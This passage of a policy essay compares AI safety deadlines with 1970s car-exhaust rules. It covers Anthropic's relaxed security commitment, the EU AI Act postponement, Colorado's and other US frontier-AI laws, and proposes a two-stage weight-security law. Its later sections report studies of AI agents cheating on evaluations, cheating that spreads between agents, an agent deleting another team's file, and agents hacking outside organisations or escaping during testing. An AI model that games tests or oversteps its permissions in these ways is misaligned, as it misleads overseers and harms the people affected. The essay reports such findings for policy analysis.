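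That is a good argument against leaving a false promise in place, but there were more than three choices. Anthropic could have been honest about missing the target and still kept Level 4 security as a firm requirement, with a later date and an outside body to approve any further extension. It could also have promised a minimum number of staff for the work, as Williams and Freund suggest for the Roadmap. Congress did something similar in 1977, when it relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides but made carmakers keep building cars that met the old one.

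The critics are more convincing about how the change affected trust, and the defenders are more convincing about what would have happened if Anthropic had kept the original wording. Neither argument shows whether Anthropic could have met the old standard, and events the following autumn made that question more pressing.

### The threshold arrives

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic amended its share prospectus to say that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on any current model. The day before, it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and stated in an accompanying document that this model did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

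The timing fits the idea that companies admit more when an admission has milder consequences, since the declaration did not require a pause under the new policy. But METR had published its review five days earlier, so the chance of being contradicted had also risen. A company can also be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus. Any of these could explain the declaration, as could stronger evidence, which is the simplest explanation.

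The current policy now requires Anthropic to do ambitious security research, keep central records of all its critical AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically, and get outside review of its reports on this work. Under version 2.2, a similar threshold would have required security against theft by states. Anthropic might not have declared that threshold reached, because it was defined differently, by what a model could do. Even so, Anthropic removed a very expensive requirement about nine months before declaring that its research had reached roughly the stage for which it had written the requirement.

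Anthropic then slowed down anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay on 30 November that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. More than 100 employees moved to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could "keep up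 with the pace of development".

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei, its chief executive, had recommended 60 to 90 days. He said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

These steps weaken the claim that a company cannot slow down unless its competitors do. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If that is right, a company can withstand a six-week delay but might not withstand one of six months. Building security against hostile states could take far longer than six weeks. The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will accept some competitive loss for safety, but it doesn't show whether the company could have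 met the old policy's requirements and stayed competitive.

### What would show whether the claim is strategic

Anthropic's infeasibility claim is that the company could not build the required security alone and that waiting while it tried was not a viable option. These two parts need different evidence.

For security, the most useful records would be Anthropic's plans from 2024 and 2025. If managers assigned staff to Level 4, set a schedule and then met obstacles that money could not remove, the claim was probably honest. If they never funded the work, or if the security team thought it could reach Level 4 but managers disliked the cost, the claim would look more like the carmakers' in the 1960s. If another developer or a cloud company reached Level 4 without government help, that would show the standard is feasible, as Volvo's clean car did in 1976.

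The claim about waiting is harder to test because it mixes what Anthropic can do with what it wants to do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Such views can be sincere, but a company that thinks a pause would be a mistake has little reason to find out how long a pause it could survive.

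Anthropic also has a strong commercial motive. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. It had about $131 billion on hand, so a few months without a new model would not bankrupt it. But it needs growing revenue to pay for the roughly $800 billion it had promised to spend on computing power. Internal forecasts of what a delay of three, six or twelve months would cost, especially any made before February 2026, would show whether the company believed its public argument.

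Anthropic's future behaviour will also help show whether it is holding back from its own industry recommendations only because its competitors would not stop. If so, it should welcome a rule that stops all of them, and adopt the recommendations once the rule exists. Amodei has called for legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. But supporting a general principle commits a company to little, so a better test is whether Anthropic backs a specific bill that would impose Level 4 security on itself as well as its rivals.

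On present evidence, the claim about competition looks mostly sincere. Williams and Freund, who criticised the change on other grounds, agree that the collective action problem is real. The claim about security is probably correct for Level 5 and unproven for Level 4, where work may still have been held back. Outsiders could not examine a carmaker's plans until prosecutors subpoenaed them, but Anthropic has let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and they could ask to see its security plans without a lawsuit.

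## 2024 to 2026: AI laws with deadlines, and their postponement

Legislators postponed the main deadlines in the first broad AI laws in both Europe and the United States, even though a law takes longer to change than a safety framework, which a developer can rewrite whenever it likes. The European Union postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI by 16 months, in a regulation that took effect six days before the original deadline. Colorado postponed its law and then replaced it with a weaker one. The deadlines in American laws aimed at frontier developers have not moved so far, but these laws mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents, which companies already know how to do.

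### What the AI Act required

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages over three years. The most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Examples in the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI that assists in robotic surgery. Providers must manage risks, keep records, let people oversee the system, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The deadline for most of these systems was 2 August 2026. AI built into products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices, had another year.

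An engineer learns very little from the word "appropriate". The EU expected the detail to come from harmonised standards, technical documents that two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a standard gives a "presumption of conformity" once the Commission has checked it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. A company can also comply without a standard, but it has to work out for itself what the law means and defend its answer to a regulator.

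### Late standards and a request for a pause

In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. In 2025 it moved that deadline to August 2026, the month companies would have to comply. Even with that extension, the timeline projected the first standards for the second half of 2026.

Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, a group that works on AI standards, blames the scale of the task and disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods and participation. In another article, Smith adds that the EU wanted standards in areas where "there is no existing state of the art". A standards committee usually writes down what good engineers already do, but for parts of the AI Act, the committee first had to decide what good practice was.

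CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an "exceptional and temporary measure" to try to catch up. If the public consultation on a draft went well, they would skip the final vote and save any comments for the next version. The quality management standard gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was ten weeks after the original deadline for high-risk systems.

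Most national governments were late too. Each of the 27 EU member states had to tell the Commission by August 2025 which office would be its contact point for enforcement. Only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be "no pause", but four months later the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems.

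### The Digital Omnibus

The proposal of 19 November 2025 was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with a latest possible date for each group of systems. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, kept the latest dates but dropped the link to the Commission's confirmation. Companies therefore got fixed dates to plan around, but the rules can't start sooner if the standards are ready early.

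The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. The table shows what it changed and what it kept.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
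| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
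| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

For some systems, the delay will last much longer than 16 months. The high-risk rules do not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. The new regulation clarifies that this exemption covers later copies of the same model. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to new customers for years without complying, while a rival that launches in January 2028 would have to comply at once.

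Carmakers had no such exemption, because every new car had to meet the limits for its model year, however old the design. Software changes often, so many AI exemptions may be short. But the rule still rewards companies for launching before the deadline and then leaving the design unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs have not changed.

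The EU also set no interim standard like the one the EPA imposed on carmakers in 1973, so providers of high-risk AI do not have to comply even partially with the AI Act's high-risk rules before December 2027.

### Why the dates for general-purpose models held

The companies' letter had also asked for a pause in the rules for general-purpose models, and the guidance for those models was also late. The EU's code of practice, which describes one way to comply, was due in May 2025 and came out on 10 July, but the EU still let the duties begin on schedule about three weeks later.

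One likely reason is that the act left a year between the start of the duties and the first possible fines. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes how its AI Office spent that year talking with developers about compliance. The most advanced developers already had to notify the Commission about their models and assess and reduce "systemic" (very large-scale) risks. Enforcement was also simpler to organise because one central office supervises a small number of companies, while the high-risk rules depend on authorities in 27 countries and cover far more companies.

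This comparison weakens the claim that late standards made postponement unavoidable. The EU could have started the high-risk duties on time and delayed only the fines. That would have left smaller companies guessing what regulators wanted, but it would have kept some pressure on all companies to prepare.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The office prefers to start with talks. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal questions on 24 August. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

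That investigation may expose a gap in the law, because it is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. If the Act does not, its duties may start too late for some of the most dangerous failures.

The office is also small for this job. In July it had 145 staff, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups urging the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". That fits the economics of credible deadlines, since companies will judge the chance of enforcement partly by what happens to the first offender.

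### Were companies unready, or regulators?

The EU attributed its postponement of the high-risk rules mostly to delays on its own side. The 2026 regulation cites missing standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, and concludes that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. It does not find that companies were unable to build compliant systems. By contrast, the EPA granted carmakers a suspension in 1973 after months of argument about what they could design and produce.

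The record supports the EU's account. Anyone could check that the quality standard was late and that most governments had missed their own deadline, whereas the EPA had to rely on carmakers' test data. But the law allowed companies to comply without the standard, so its absence shows only that compliance would have been harder and riskier.

Companies also had some influence over the delay, because their experts help write the standards. In principle, they could slow that work and then be excused because the standards were not ready. Smith's account suggests that the delay came from honest disagreement and too much work rather than obstruction. Still, the 1970 Clean Air Act required carmakers that wanted a suspension to show that they had made a good-faith effort to prepare. The AI postponement had no such requirement and applied equally to companies that had prepared and those that had not.

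Supporters of the postponement argue that enforcing vague duties before the standards exist would waste money and lead countries to interpret the duties differently. The argument is strong in the case of smaller companies, which can least afford lawyers to work out what the duties require. More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the wider Omnibus package as a rollback of fundamental rights. The delay for high-risk AI means that people such as job applicants and borrowers must wait longer for protection against faulty systems.

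Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the postponement from the opposite position, that the high-risk rules demand too much. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU has only given itself more time.

One postponement was reasonable, given how much of the preparation was missing. But the rules could be postponed again, because the Commission, the standards bodies and national governments face no penalty for being late. Under the regulation, the Commission "should ensure" that support arrives in time, but its guidance on how providers should monitor systems after sale isn't due until 2 September 2027, only three months before the main rules begin.

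### Colorado

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, resembled the EU's high-risk rules. Companies that developed or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and housing, had to assess their systems' effects every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before then, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Companies therefore had good reason to doubt the date from the start.

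Legislators could not agree on changes to the law in 2025, and in a special session that August they only moved its date to 30 June 2026. Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that Polis was worried about high costs for businesses and for state and local government. That concern is about whether the law was worth its cost, which more time alone could not settle.

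Colorado abandoned the new date too. After a federal lawsuit challenged the law, the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, Polis signed a replacement that starts on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the 2024 act will never take effect.

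Colorado's replacement law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. It still requires disclosure of AI use and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The EU eased some requirements when it rewrote its law but kept most of the high-risk duties, whereas in Colorado the extension gave opponents time to remove the hardest duties. The best defence of the result is that a narrow law may protect people better than a broad one that the state doesn't enforce, provided it enforces the narrow one.

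### American dates for frontier developers

Three states have laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, and New York had opened registration for developers by November 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The main duties in California and New York apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

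Six companies have also accepted federal dates. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House Accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The Accord had no dates until the companies met officials on 3 December.

| Date | Source | What is due | Who checks |
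|---|---|---|---|
| Since 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious safety incidents within 15 days | The state's emergency office receives reports, and the attorney general can sue |
| 31 December 2026 | White House Accord | Form an internal safety team; hire an outside auditor; announce a plan for technical controls | No regulator |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | A new state office, and the attorney general can sue |
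| 1 January 2027 | Illinois's SB 315 | Duties similar to California's and New York's | The state |
| 31 January 2027 | White House Accord | Have minimum internal standards for the controls; aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | The company's own board |
| From 2028 | Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | An outside auditor |

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. A $1 million fine may be enough to make a company publish a document that costs little to write, but it would not make one spend hundreds of millions on security or hold back a model worth billions.

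The administration deliberately left fines out of the Accord. At the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Some of the Accord's promises are easy to check. By early January, anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies also promised minimum standards for their controls without saying how strict the standards will be. The controls are meant to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). That is a serious technical goal, but the January deadline requires only that each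 company have an internal standard for it.

The state dates are firmer because they are in statutes, although a lawsuit can weaken a statute before it takes effect, as happened in Colorado. President Trump has also challenged state AI laws by executive order, so the federal government could threaten the New York and Illinois dates even if neither state wants to move them.

### Process duties and technology-forcing duties

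A process duty requires a company to do or publish something, such as a risk assessment, an incident report or an audit. A technology-forcing duty requires its product to reach a result that no existing product can reach. A company can comply fully with a process duty while its product stays exactly as dangerous as before. That is mostly true of the American frontier laws and the Accord, whereas carmakers could meet the 1970 limits only by making exhaust cleaner.

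California's law goes slightly beyond disclosure by requiring a developer to follow the framework it publishes, which lets the state enforce a promise that was voluntary. But the developer still writes the framework and may weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California could therefore punish Anthropic for breaking its policy, but not for rewriting it as it did in February 2026.

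In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Some European duties come closer to technology-forcing. AI companies must mark generated text, sound, images and video so that software can detect them, and nobody has a dependable way to do this for text that people can edit. According to 高, OpenAI's marking tools covered audio in August 2026, and the company planned to extend them to text as standards matured. But the AI Act requires reliable marking only "as far as this is technically feasible", so a company that cannot do it has a defence and does not need an extension.

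The new ban on sexual images made without consent has a similar limit. A company whose general image generator could foreseeably produce them must have reasonable safeguards. Under the regulation, these are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. This is a requirement about results, but the benchmark is the best methods available today. The same is broadly true of the "appropriate" accuracy required of high-risk systems, although some standards had to go beyond established practice.

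The EU's requirement that the most advanced developers reduce systemic risks is the most likely source of a technology-forcing duty. The law sets no numerical limit, but the AI Office can order a developer to take specific measures or to withdraw a model. If the office ordered a safeguard that nobody had yet built and set a deadline, the developer would be in much the same position as a carmaker in 1970. The office has not published such an order.

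This limits what the AI postponements can teach about forcing new technology. The EU delayed its rules mainly because public institutions and standards bodies were not ready, and Colorado's governor objected to the cost. Neither government had to decide whether a safety technology was achievable, which was the hardest question for the EPA. Similarly, if New York's date holds in January, it will show that a state can make companies publish plans and report incidents on time, but it will provide little evidence about whether a government could enforce a deadline for a safeguard that does not yet exist.

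Process duties such as regular incident reports and independent audits could still make such a date easier to set. They would give regulators some of the evidence in advance that the EPA had to subpoena in 1972, if the auditors examine the safeguards themselves as well as the paperwork.

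## How a dated AI safety obligation could be made to hold

A duty to protect model weights from theft probably suits a deadline better than any other duty a government could impose on AI developers. Inspectors can check locks, networks and staff access even when nobody agrees on how dangerous the model is. The buildings and hardware also take years to prepare, so a date announced early can change what a company builds. But legislators could not simply copy the 1970 exhaust rules, because dangerous abilities arrive at unpredictable times and a company cannot recover a model once someone has copied it.

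### How AI differs from car exhaust

Car exhaust had an agreed unit, grams per mile, and a standard driving test. Most AI safety properties have neither. One example is how often a model cheats on a task, perhaps by searching the internet for the answer. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites two earlier audits of cybersecurity tests. One, by the US standards agency NIST, found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and the other found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis tested 22 models and found it in 37.1% of successful runs.

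The audits covered different models and did not all count the same thing. Strict warnings in the wording of the task also cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. A legal limit of 10% would therefore mean little until a regulator had specified the tasks, the instructions and the method of counting.

Security comes closer to having a unit of measurement, though current standards are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard for lacking a numerical target. Under it, Anthropic itself judges whether its measures make it "highly protected" against most attackers.

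Some controls do have physical units. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a nonprofit task force, propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave the sealed part of a network that holds the weights. If the weights take up W bytes and the connection carries B bytes a second, copying them out takes about

W / B seconds.

With transfers limited to one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy two terabytes. An inspector can measure that limit much as the EPA measured exhaust. The limit would not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so a full standard also needs controls that are harder to measure, such as staff vetting.

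Timing is a bigger problem because Congress gave carmakers a calendar date, but nobody knows when a model will cross a capability threshold. The closest precedent is California's 1963 law, but its deadline started running when a safeguard became available rather than when a danger appeared, which gave carmakers a reason to hide their own progress. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules triggered by dangerous abilities would similarly discourage developers from looking for them. California avoided the problem because outside firms submitted devices. For AI, outside evaluators would have to look for the dangerous abilities.

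Models also change much faster than cars did. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In September, shortly before the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

Security has the opposite difficulty, because some measures take longer to put in place than a model's lifetime. Thiergart and colleagues say that companies must plan secure buildings and specialised chips years ahead. They want developers to be capable of Level 5 security, the highest on RAND's scale, by 2028 or 2029, and able to activate it within six months of deciding to. RAND said in 2024 that investment might have to start immediately. A deadline that started running only when a model crossed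 a threshold would therefore leave too little time for this work.

### When delay is expensive

The D.C. Circuit thought in 1973 that another year of slightly dirtier cars would do little harm. With AI, the court's method of weighing the harm of wrongly granting an extension against the harm of wrongly refusing one can favour refusal.

Let C be the cost of stopping a company that cannot comply, and H the expected harm from the extra months of weaker protection. Granting the extension costs H whether or not the company needed it. Refusing costs C, but only if the company really cannot comply. If p is the chance that it can, and the ordinary cost of complying is small, refusal is better when

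p > 1 − H/C.

If H is a fifth of C, the regulator should refuse only when it is more than 80% sure that the company can comply. If H is four-fifths of C, it need only be more than 20% sure. If H is greater than C, the regulator should refuse every time.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a hostile state steals the weights during the delay and does $1 trillion of damage with them. H is then $20 billion, which could easily exceed the cost of keeping one model switched off for a few months. These figures are invented, and H is extremely hard to estimate. A regulator who overestimated it would refuse extensions that companies needed, but assuming that a delay would do little harm, because delays did little harm with cars, could be a much worse mistake.

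### A security deadline in two stages

A law could require Level 4 security, which should protect a model's weights from theft by hostile states. Its first stage would require preparation by a calendar date, giving any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research two years to get its buildings, hardware and staff ready. The spending test comes from sample wording by Ball and Ramakrishnan, who prefer it because spending is easier to track than a model's abilities and changes less quickly. It also spares small companies. But a company could build a dangerous model for less than that, so legislators would have to revisit the figure.

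The second stage would start when a model crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The company would then have six months to bring the model under full Level 4 protection. Developers already accept the basic idea in their published policies, which tie the security of weights to capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A law would stop them from rewriting the requirement as the deadline approached.

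Anthropic declared its own threshold for automated research met on 10 November 2026. If the law had been in force and used that threshold, the dates would have been as follows.

| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 10 November 2026 | The six months begin, and an interim standard applies |
| 10 May 2027 | Level 4 security is due |
| 10 August 2027 | The only extension ends, if the regulator granted one |
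| 10 November 2027 | The company can no longer pay a fee instead of complying, and must take the model offline |

Inspectors would check each control, and a hired team would attack the system without warning. Both tests are needed because inspection alone can miss a weakness in how two working controls interact, and a single failed attack might only mean that the attackers were unlucky.

A public agency would decide whether the company complied. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, each company chooses which models need protection, and its own chief security officer or site manager can approve the buildings. That may be practical for a voluntary standard, but in a law it would let the company decide when its deadline had arrived.

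The agency would need outside auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks testing a system, mostly by sending it requests as a customer would. At the next level, they spend months inside the company, where they can interview staff and read internal documents, including records of how it divided its computing power. Auditing compliance with a security deadline requires at least this second level. The same records would help show whether a company had tried to meet the deadline or had held back the work.

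An audit that takes months suits a data centre better than a model, because the company may have replaced the model before the auditors finish. Licensing every model before release, much as the EPA certifies each type of car, would raise a similar problem, since the agency would have to judge new models every few weeks. The agency could instead license the data centre and forbid the company from running a model above the threshold anywhere else. Such a licence would not show that the model itself behaves safely.

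Tests for dangerous abilities are often inconclusive. If an independent evaluator could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, the six-month period would start unless the company showed that the model had not crossed it. A company that asked for more time would have to hand over its schedules, budgets and instructions to engineers. If a company had not run tests it should have run, their absence would count against it, whereas missing tests helped General Motors in 1973.

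The agency could grant one three-month extension and would have to decide within 30 days. A year would be too long, since a developer might train several better models in that time. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts leading developers at about Level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and insiders but not states. The interim standard would therefore require Level 3 plus every Level 4 control the company already had working. It could also confine the weights to one site and require two people to approve any access to them. This would reduce H, and so make a short extension easier to justify.

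**A rising fee.** After the extension, a company that had met most of the standard could pay to keep using the model for up to three months. Let A be what a company would save each month by ignoring the standard altogether, and s the share of the standard that it has not met. The fee in month t could be

1.2 × A × s × 1.5ᵗ⁻¹.

If A is $100 million and the company has missed a quarter of the standard, it pays $30 million in the first month, $45 million in the second and $67.5 million in the third. The total of $142.5 million is nearly twice the $75 million it saved.

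The difficulty is estimating A, which should include the value of staying ahead of competitors. If that were worth another $500 million a month, a fee based only on the cost of security would be far too low. Because the fee could be set too low, the company would eventually have to take the model offline. It could still sell its older models, so this threat would be more believable than the threat to close a car company.

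To protect companies that meet the date, the agency could divide the fees among them. These companies would then have a reason to tell the regulator that the standard was feasible, as the catalyst maker Engelhard did in 1972. They would also have a reason to exaggerate their competitors' failings, so auditors would need to check their claims.

History supports some of these parts much better than others.

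| Part of the law | Closest precedent | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation by a calendar date | After the EPA refused a delay in 1972, carmakers hurried to prepare for converters | Whether spending identifies the right AI companies |
| Clock that starts at a threshold | California's 1963 law | Starting the clock when a danger appears |
| Outside evidence | National Academy of Sciences reports on car exhaust | Giving auditors months of access to a developer's secrets |
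| One extension with an interim standard | The EPA's 1973 suspension | Stopping legislators from adding more, as Congress did in 1974 |
| Rising fee | Penalties for truck engines since 1985 | Setting a price when the harm may be irreversible |
| Payments to companies that comply | Truck penalties that tried to remove the laggard's advantage | Paying the leader directly |

The deadline that starts when a model crosses a threshold has the weakest support. If it failed because nobody could agree that a model had crossed it, the first stage would still have made companies prepare.

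### What a gap between developers can prove

A regulator deciding whether a standard is feasible would want to know whether anyone has already met it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, provides such evidence on cheating by AI agents. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was using.

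| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These results would refute a claim that no advanced agent can stay below, say, 10% on this test. Volvo's clean car refuted similar claims about nitrogen oxides in 1976. A developer would also struggle to blame a failure on its model's ability. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the British government's AI testers at AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, and they think training methods matter a great deal.

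The results do not prove that xAI could match OpenAI within a given number of months. Ford and Chrysler could license Honda's engine, but a developer may not know how a competitor trained its agent. The gap between Google's own models is better evidence of what Google can do, because Google already has the methods behind Gemini 4, but applying them to another model might take time or make that model less useful.

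The measurements are also imprecise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so a regulator could not tell whether the model met a 5% limit. The uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data. If the measured rate were 4.1%, Gray Swan would need about 13 times as much data to be confident that the true rate was below 5%, or more than 300 scenarios instead of 25.

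A low rate of cheating on one test may not carry over to other settings, either. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and the share that cheated reached 94% when the teammate's cheating had succeeded. Companies increasingly use agents in teams, so a rule based on tests of single agents could miss much of the cheating.

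The leading company also varies from test to test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read. A regulator should therefore compare developers on the specific property the rule covers, and if one developer does well, look more closely at any claim that the rule can't be met.

### Would enforceable pledges be enough?

Some people would let companies choose whether to make a safety promise and punish only those that break one. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this as a race between two companies. Working carefully costs extra and limits a company to speed 1, while working carelessly lets it move at a higher speed, s, with a chance d of a disaster that wipes out its gains if it wins.

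When the prize at the end is much larger than anything the companies earn along the way, two careful companies do better than two careless ones if

d > 1 − 1/s.

But a careless company takes the whole prize from a careful competitor. Careful work therefore spreads through the industry only if the risk is higher still:

d > 1 − 1/(3s).

If careless work is 1.5 times as fast, the limits are 33% and 78%. Between these limits, both companies would be better off if both were careful, but competition pushes them to be careless.

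Han and colleagues then let companies pledge to be careful. A pledge takes effect only if both companies make it, and a company that breaks it has to slow down. In their simulation, companies copied whichever strategies earned the most. When the risk was low, companies declined to pledge and took risks that paid off. When the risk was between the two limits, pledges reduced careless work, especially where punishing others was costly. Companies willing to pledge did careful work only if their competitor pledged too, so no company gained a lead by refusing. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

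In the model, a disaster hurts only the company that causes it. If it also did damage to everyone else worth ten times the prize, careless work at the same speed of 1.5 would be worthwhile for society only when the risk was below about 3%, instead of 33%. Most arguments for regulating frontier AI concern this kind of damage, so a company's freedom to refuse the pledge becomes much harder to defend.

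The pledges in the model are also binding, unlike the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's policy. A better comparison is the National Low Emission Vehicle programme, which carmakers joined partly because they feared a patchwork of state rules. Developers might not accept a binding pledge without a similar threat.

### When a weak rule makes things worse

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a safety rule can reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. In their simplest model, a developer builds a general system with safety level x. Another company adapts it for customers and raises the level to y. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals y. If the companies share it equally, their profits are

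developer: y/2 − x²

adapting company: y/2 − (y − x)².

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. If the government requires 0.49, but only from the adapting company, the developer can stop working on safety and leave it all to its partner. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245. The partner's profit falls almost to zero, but it still complies because it would earn nothing by refusing. The product ends up slightly less safe than without the rule. With an equal share of revenue, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so safety can fall by as much as a quarter.

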